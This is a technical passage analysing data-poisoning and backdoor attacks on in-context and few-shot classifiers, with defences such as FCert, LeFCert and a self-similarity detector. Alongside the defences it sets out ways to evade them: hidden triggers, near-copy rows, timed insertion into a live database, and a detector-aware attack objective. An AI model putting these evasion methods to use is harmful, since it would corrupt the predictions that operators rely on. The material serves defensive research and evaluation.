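An untargeted attacker has to outweigh the correctly labelled examples around many queries at once. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among the 25 nearest examples, all of them malicious traffic, and the attacker has relabelled a random 20% of malicious examples as benign. On average, five of the 25 votes are wrong, and the chance of at least 13 wrong votes is about 0.04%. If the attacker relabels 40%, the chance rises to about 15%. This may be why accuracy barely changes when the attacker relabels few examples, then falls quickly as the number grows.

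The single-query attacker needs to win only one such vote and can place the false rows where they most affect it. The trigger attacker does something similar for many queries. One of the triggers that Nassiri and colleagues used has such extreme values that few genuine rows resemble it. The context rows most like a triggered query are then the poisoned ones, all labelled "benign". Ten poisoned rows in 2,000 can be enough because there are few correctly labelled rows nearby to outweigh them.

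Nassiri and colleagues measure the two attacks differently, which widens the gap between their reported results. They score relabelling by its effect on all ordinary queries, but score the trigger only on malicious queries that carry it. If 1% of incoming queries were malicious and carried the trigger, an attack that always succeeded would lower overall accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas relabelling lowered TabICL's accuracy by more than ten. Relabelling can therefore cause more mistakes in total, although the trigger gives an attacker more control.

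Nassiri and colleagues also trained XGBoost on clean rows, and it never labelled triggered malicious traffic as benign, so the trigger does not fool every classifier by itself. They did not train XGBoost on poisoned data, so this result does not show whether it would resist poisoning. A closer control would follow Alparslan's design and put the trigger on the same context rows while keeping their true labels. If triggered queries were still classified as benign, the unusual values would be responsible, and the false labels would not be needed.

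### Checks that would reveal each attack

Measuring accuracy on trusted queries can reveal broad relabelling, especially if the user calculates recall for each class. The other attacks require checks on the examples themselves:

| Attack | Check | How an attacker could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger in a few-shot support set | Look through the images and labels | Hide the trigger with small pixel changes |
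| Hidden trigger in a few-shot support set | Compare the support images' features with those of trusted photographs of the same classes | Make smaller changes, at some cost in success |
| Backdoor in the starting weights | Compare predictions with those of a separately trained model on inputs that carry the key | Keep the key secret |
| False copy of one query | Search the context for duplicates of each query | Use a near copy |
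| Extreme trigger values in a table | Look for groups of rows that share unusual values | Use a weaker trigger |

The check for hidden triggers is untested. It relies on the attack moving the features of one class towards those of patched images and the features of the other classes away from them, so the differences from the features of trusted photographs should share a common direction. Trimmed-mean defences, which discard outlying support examples, may not help because the attacker has changed every image in the class.

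In Alparslan's tests, the duplicate search found every false copy, but it also flagged an average of 2% of ordinary test rows. The false alarm rate was zero or close to it on most datasets, but 29% on one set of breast-scan data, where many genuine rows were identical. The search has to run before every prediction because the operator does not know which query an attacker has chosen.

A user could also remove each context row in turn and have the model predict its label from the rest. This should expose a single false copy, because the model labelled the target correctly before the attack. With two copies, however, the remaining one would support the false label. By Alparslan's figures, one copy flips 53% of TabICL's predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, so the check would miss a two-copy attack about that often. It would miss a three-copy attack about 79% of the time for TabICL and 90% for TabPFN.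 Tan and colleagues' altered photographs defeated a similar check, because the learner recognised each one from the others.

This check would also produce many false alarms. The two models mislabelled 11% to 12% of the targets even without an attack. If they mislabelled context rows at the same rate, the check would flag more than 260 genuine rows in a context of 2,400.

A well-timed attack can evade any of these checks. If the model reads its context from a live database, an attacker can add a false row just before a prediction and delete it afterwards. Alparslan recommends recording the context used for each prediction, along with where it came from. Without that record, an investigator could repeat the query later, get the correct answer and find no sign of the attack.

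## Comparing defences under each attack setting

Certified defences limit how far altered examples can change a prediction, rather than trying to detect them. They guarantee this limit against every attack within a stated budget. Certified accuracy is the share of queries whose correct label has this guarantee. It depends on the classifier, the changes the budget allows and whether the attacker may prepare a different support set for each query.

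### How FCert limits the effect of an altered example

FCert, the defence of Wang and colleagues, works on the features of a frozen encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2. It labels a query in four steps:

1. Measure the distance from the query's feature vector to that of every support example.
2. Sort the distances within each class, and drop the $K'$ largest and the $K'$ smallest.
3. Average the remaining distances. This is the class's robust distance.
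4. Give the query the label of the class with the smallest robust distance.

If $d_1^c \le d_2^c \le \dots \le d_K^c$ are the sorted distances for class $c$, the robust distance is

$$R^c=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c$$

By default, Wang and colleagues drop as many distances as they can while leaving at least one. With five examples per class, $K'=2$, so only the median distance remains.

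An attacker who alters $T$ examples of a class changes at most $T$ of its distances. To make the class seem as far away as possible, the attacker takes the $T$ nearest examples and moves them beyond the farthest one. The average then covers distances $T$ places further up the sorted list. To make a class seem as near as possible, the attacker does the reverse. For $T\le K'$, the robust distance therefore stays between

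$$\underline{R}^c(T)=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i^c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline{R}^c(T)=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i^c$$

If the attacker alters more than $K'$ examples of a class, some of the altered distances enter the average, and the upper limit disappears.

Suppose an episode has two classes with five photographs each. A cat query is at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 from the cat photographs and 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 from the dog photographs. The medians are 3 and 8, so FCert labels the query "cat". If the attacker moves the nearest cat photograph to a distance of 100, the cat median rises only to 4. The cat mean would rise from 3.2 to 23, above the dog mean of 7.8.

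The table shows the worst the attacker can do with each combination of altered photographs:

| Cats altered | Dogs altered | Largest cat median | Smallest dog median | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | cat |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | cat |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | cat |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | cat |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | dog |

The attack in the last row is easy to carry out. The attacker replaces the two nearest cat photographs with copies of the farthest one, and the two farthest dog photographs with copies of the nearest one. Wang and colleagues use copies in a similar way to prove that their limit is tight, meaning that raising $T$ by one allows some attack to change the prediction or produce a tie.

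### The same T under two budgets

Wang and colleagues define two budgets. The group budget lets the attacker alter $T$ examples in the whole support set, while the individual budget allows $T$ in each class, so up to $C\times T$ in an episode with $C$ classes. In the example, no attack that alters two photographs in total changes the label, but an attack that alters two in each class does. The query therefore counts towards certified accuracy at $T=2$ only under the group budget.

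In a five-way episode, the individual budget allows five times as many altered examples. For a single query, though, it is worth at most twice the group budget. An attacker who wants a cat query labelled "dog" gains nothing from altering foxes, owls or hares, so only the $T$ cats and the $T$ dogs matter. A query that is safe under a group budget of $2T$ must be safe under an individual budget of $T$. Certified accuracy $A$ therefore satisfies

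$$A_{\text{group}}(2T)\;\le\;A_{\text{individual}}(T)\;\le\;A_{\text{group}}(T)$$

The inequality is useful because Wang and colleagues show their certified accuracies under both budgets only as graphs. Lai and colleagues report numerical results for FCert under the group budget, from a 5-way 10-shot episode with CLIP and 100 queries per class. The inequality can be used to convert these results into ranges for the individual budget. CIFAR-FS is a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, and tieredImageNet is a larger relative of miniImageNet.

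| T | CIFAR-FS, group | CIFAR-FS, individual (calculated) | tieredImageNet, group | tieredImageNet, individual (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | 72–80% | 82% | 76–82% |
| 2 | 72% | 37–72% | 76% | 49–76% |
| 3 | 61% | at most 61% | 64% | at most 64% |
| 4 | 37% | at most 37% | 49% | at most 49% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from one episode per dataset, so they could differ considerably with other classes or support photographs. Readers who need exact figures for the individual budget can run Wang and colleagues' published code, which has a separate option for each budget.

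Certified accuracy falls to zero at $T=5$ because of how FCert trims distances. With ten examples per class, it drops the four smallest and four largest distances and averages the middle two. An attacker who alters five examples of one class controls one of those two, so no query has a guarantee, however well the encoder separates the classes.

Accuracy collapses similarly under actual attacks. In one test, Wang and colleagues attacked FCert on 15-way 15-shot bird classification under the individual budget, with $K'=5$. Accuracy was 98.0% on clean data, 94.0% with four altered examples per class, 53.6% with six and zero with eight. These results under attack come from a single attack method, so a stronger one might lower accuracy further. Certified accuracy cannot exceed these figures.

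Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum under any attack of a given size, whereas accuracy measured under one attack might fall further under a stronger one. Wang and colleagues could not certify prototypical networks or linear probes, so they attacked them and found their accuracy lower than FCert's certified accuracy. This shows that FCert is more robust, because its guaranteed minimum is higher than their accuracy under an attack that may not be their worst. If the undefended classifiers had scored higher, the comparison would have been inconclusive, because the attack on them might have been weak.

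### Five altered examples in one class or in five

The placement of altered examples can matter more than their number. Suppose an attacker alters five of the 25 photographs in a 5-way 5-shot episode. If one is in each class, every class still has four clean photographs. The median distance then lies within the range of the clean distances, and FCert can certify any query whose classes are far enough apart. If all five are in the cat class, no clean cat photographs remain, and the attacker controls the median distance for that class.

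On CIFAR-FS, an individual budget of $T=1$ allows five altered photographs, one per class, and leaves certified accuracy at 72% or more. A group budget of $T=4$ allows only four, but the attacker may put them all in one class, and certified accuracy is 37%.

FCert can give a guarantee against the attack in Oldewage and colleagues' main untargeted experiment, which altered 20% of the examples in every class. In a five-shot episode, that is an individual budget of $T=1$. The guarantee doesn't cover Tan and colleagues' one-class attack, which alters all five photographs of its target class, so no rule for averaging them can recover what the class looks like. It also doesn't cover the hidden-trigger attack, which alters every support image.

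An evaluator should state both the total number of altered examples and the largest number in any one class, because "20% of the support set" could mean one photograph per class or an entire class.

FCert's guarantee also covers only changes to the support set. Wang and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the encoder, and they leave trigger attacks to future work because those attacks also alter queries. A certificate for a cat photograph does not apply to the same photograph with a yellow square added in the corner. Robust training addresses altered queries but provides no guarantee.

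### Adding the class names

FCert looks only at images. Lai and colleagues' defence, LeFCert, also uses CLIP's text encoder, which turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector $t_c$ that the attacker cannot alter. The score of a class is

$$R^c=P^c+\lambda\,\bar q^{\,c}\,d(f_{\text{query}},t_c)$$

and the class with the lowest score wins. To get $P^c$, LeFCert lists the distances from the query to the class's support examples, drops the largest and smallest as FCert does, and adds up the rest. To get $\bar q^{\,c}$, it lists the distances from the support examples to the class name, drops the same number at each end, and averages the rest. The last factor is the distance from the query to the class name, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the text. With $\lambda=0$, LeFCert is the same as FCert.

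Altered photographs can still affect the text part because it includes their distances to the class name, so LeFCert drops the extremes of both lists. In the cat example, two altered photographs in each class could push the image part of the score to 6 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". If the text part is at worst 3 for "cat" and at best 5 for "dog", the totals are 9 and 10, and the query keeps its "cat" label because the lower total wins.

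Two details of the paper could mislead someone implementing it. Lai and colleagues want the name to count more when the support examples lie close to it, but after they replace similarities with distances, their formula gives the name more weight when the examples lie further away. Their theorem also sorts the distances from largest to smallest, but its limits are correct only when the distances are sorted from smallest to largest, as in the proof's lemma.

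The table compares the two defences on 5-way 10-shot tasks under the group budget:

| Dataset | FCert, clean | FCert, T = 3 | LeFCert, clean | LeFCert, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 88% | 72% | 98% | 96% |
| tieredImageNet | 92% | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| CUB (birds) | 96% | 66% | 96% | 84% |

On tieredImageNet, LeFCert has a certified accuracy of 92%, compared with 70% for FCert. Part of this 22-point gap comes from LeFCert's six-point lead in accuracy on clean data, and the rest comes from wider margins between classes. On the bird photographs, the two defences are equally accurate without an attack, so the whole 18-point gap in certified accuracy comes from wider margins.

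These percentages come from ten episodes with five queries each. On tieredImageNet, LeFCert certified 46 of 50 queries and FCert 35. If the queries were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 7 to 37 percentage points. The small sample matters more for closer comparisons. DPA, an older defence that splits the support set into groups, trains a classifier on each and combines their votes, certified 33 queries (66%) on tieredImageNet, two fewer than FCert.

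The comparison lacks a simple baseline in which CLIP classifies from the class names alone, without support photographs. An attacker who can alter only these photographs cannot affect this classifier, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy for every $T$. LeFCert's certified accuracy is zero from $T=5$, and it is lower than the baseline's at any $T$ where it is below the baseline's clean accuracy. Someone choosing a defence for a CLIP-type model should measure the baseline's clean accuracy first.

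Lai and colleagues get guarantees beyond $T=4$ by assuming a weaker attacker, who can alter up to $T$ images but change each one only slightly. Their defence, a variant of LeFCert called LeFCert-LD, adds random noise to many copies of each image, removes it with a second network and averages the resulting features, which limits how far a small change can move them. On tieredImageNet at $T=7$, its certified accuracy is 48%, compared with zero for FCert and the standard LeFCert.

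The guarantees of FCert and the standard LeFCert hold even if the attacker replaces a photograph entirely, but LeFCert-LD's guarantee covers only changes with a total Euclidean size of up to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by eight brightness levels has a size of about 12, roughly 120 times that limit. LeFCert-LD's 48% therefore gives no assurance against the poisoning attacks that Xu and colleagues or Tan and colleagues tested.

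### Certifying queries one by one or together

FCert and the standard LeFCert certify each query separately, checking whether any support set within the budget would change its label. This allows the attacker a different poisoned set for each query. In most real attacks, however, the user adapts the classifier once, so the same poisoned set applies to every query. Joint certification accounts for this by finding the largest number of queries that one attack could change.

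Suppose an episode has five classes with 15 queries each, and the attacker can flip any query by altering two photographs of that query's class. The group budget is $T=2$. If each query is certified separately, certified accuracy is 0%, because the attacker could flip any one of them. Joint certified accuracy is 80%, because the budget only allows the attacker to flip the queries of one class.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker's goal. For an untargeted attack, it is 80%, because mean accuracy cannot fall below that. This is the joint certified accuracy, which *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) defines as the worst accuracy under any attack within the budget. The paper also notes that certifying a single query is the special case of a test set with one query. For a single-query attack, the figure is 0%. It is also 0% for a one-class attack, since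 the attacker can use the whole budget on cats. Joint certified accuracy over all classes can hide a ruined class, just as mean accuracy can. To cover one-class attacks, an evaluator should certify the queries of each class jointly and report the lowest result.

Ooi, in a project at Imperial College London, makes the related criticism that certifying samples separately often overestimates the attacker's impact. But separate certification is the right method if the attacker can change the support set between queries, as Alparslan's attacker can with a live database.

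Lai and colleagues' joint version, LeFCert-C, tries every way of dividing $T$ altered examples among the classes. With four examples and five classes there are 70 ways. For each one, it counts the queries without a guarantee, and it reports the worst case. On CIFAR-FS at $T=4$, certified accuracy is 94%, which Lai and colleagues compare with 37% for FCert. The two figures differ in both the classifier and the method of certification, because they certified FCert's queries one by one. Their table also has LeFCert's result for separate queries, so we can divide the gap:

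| Dataset, T = 4 | FCert, separate | LeFCert, separate | LeFCert, joint | Total gap | Part due to joint certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 37% | 90% | 94% | 57 points | 4 points |
| tieredImageNet | 49% | 71% | 85% | 36 points | 14 points |
| Cora | 17% | 24% | 41% | 24 points | 17 points |
| CiteSeer | 7% | 15% | 31% | 24 points | 16 points |

On CIFAR-FS, the changed setting accounts for only 4 points of the 57-point gap, and the better classifier accounts for the other 53. On Cora and CiteSeer, two networks of research papers linked by citations, the changed setting accounts for about two thirds or more of the gap.

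The split could differ if Lai and colleagues had also certified FCert jointly. On CIFAR-FS, FCert classifies 85% of clean queries correctly but certifies only 37%, a gap of 48 points that joint certification might partly recover. The gap for LeFCert is only nine points. FCert might gain much more than 4 points from the same change, which would shrink LeFCert's advantage. This would be easy to test, since setting $\lambda=0$ in LeFCert-C gives a joint version of FCert.

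LeFCert-C still gives the attacker too much freedom. It fixes how many photographs the attacker alters in each class, but not which ones or what they show. If two cat photographs are altered, they can be the two nearest to the query in one calculation and a different two in the calculation for another query. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) instead requires the attacker to choose one set of false labels and use it against all test points.

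The printed algorithm adds another margin of safety. If the attacker alters two cat photographs, one dog and one fox, a cat query should be checked against at most one altered photograph in any other class, but the algorithm assumes two in every other class. The guarantee holds despite both simplifications, but the true worst case may be better than 94%.

### Detecting a class whose photographs are all altered

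When an attacker alters every photograph of a class, neither FCert nor LeFCert can give a guarantee, and the user has to notice the attack. Tan and colleagues designed a detector for this case. It uses the fact that the altered photographs agree with each other, but only because of a fragile pattern in their pixels. The detector checks one class at a time:

1. Hold back one of the five support photographs and have the classifier score it, using the other four as the class's support set.
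2. Pass those four through a filter that removes fine pixel patterns, and have the classifier score the held-back photograph again.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores.

If the total is above a threshold, the detector flags the class. In symbols, with $r$ for the filter, $S_{\text{aux}}$ for the four photographs, $Q_{\text{aux}}$ for the fifth and $h$ for the classifier's raw scores, the self-similarity score is

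$$U=\big\lVert h(r(S_{\text{aux}}),Q_{\text{aux}})-h(S_{\text{aux}},Q_{\text{aux}})\big\rVert_1$$

The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Tan and colleagues trained it only on clean images, to reproduce both the pixels and the classifier's features. An autoencoder trained to reproduce only the pixels detected attacks poorly.

Tan and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned class gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On RelationNet and CAN, AUROC was between 0.974 and 0.999. In their extended paper, they added prototypical networks, where the lowest AUROC was 0.942.

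They also tried a hard-label version that holds back each of the five photographs in turn, filters the other four, and counts how often the classifier mislabels the held-back one.

| Learner | AUROC with score differences | AUROC with hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| RelationNet | 0.974–0.999 | 0.326–0.723 |
| CAN | 0.988–0.999 | 0.821–0.998 |
| Prototypical network | 0.942–0.999 | 0.558–0.997 |

The hard-label version failed on RelationNet, where two of its four results were worse than guessing. Filtering can change the scores a lot without changing the label. Even before filtering, RelationNet labelled only 83.4% of held-back clean bird photographs correctly, compared with 94.7% of photographs altered by PGD. So if the filter changes few labels, the poisoned class still has fewer mistakes than a clean one and looks safer.

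A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Tan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on clean support sets, for example so that the detector flags 5% of them. A user who checks all five classes of an episode would then get at least one false alarm in about 23% of clean episodes, if the alarms are independent. If one class in 1,000 is poisoned and the detector catches every one, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

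In Tan and colleagues' tests on CAN, detection was worse when the attacker altered only one of the five photographs. They suggest averaging over several splits of the support set. The attack was also much less successful then, and FCert can give guarantees against a single altered photograph. A user could run both defences, with the detector covering classes in which the attacker has altered most or all of the photographs. None of these studies tested that combination. Three altered photographs out of five would be a good place to start, because FCert's guarantee no longer holds at that point.

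The larger gap in the evidence is that Tan and colleagues never tested an attacker who knows about the detector. Their attacker knows the classifier's weights and design, but searches only for photographs that make it fail on the target class. An attacker who also knew the filter could look for photographs that do this and keep the self-similarity score low:

$$\max_{S'_t}\; L_t(S'_t)-\mu\,U(S'_t)$$

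Here $L_t$ is the loss on queries of the target class, averaged over different companion classes, and $\mu$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The autoencoder is a neural network, so the attacker can backpropagate through it as easily as through the classifier. An evaluator should run this attack with several values of $\mu$ and report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and the target-class recall for each. Until someone does, the AUROC of 0.974 to 0.999 applies only to attackers who don't try to avoid the detector.
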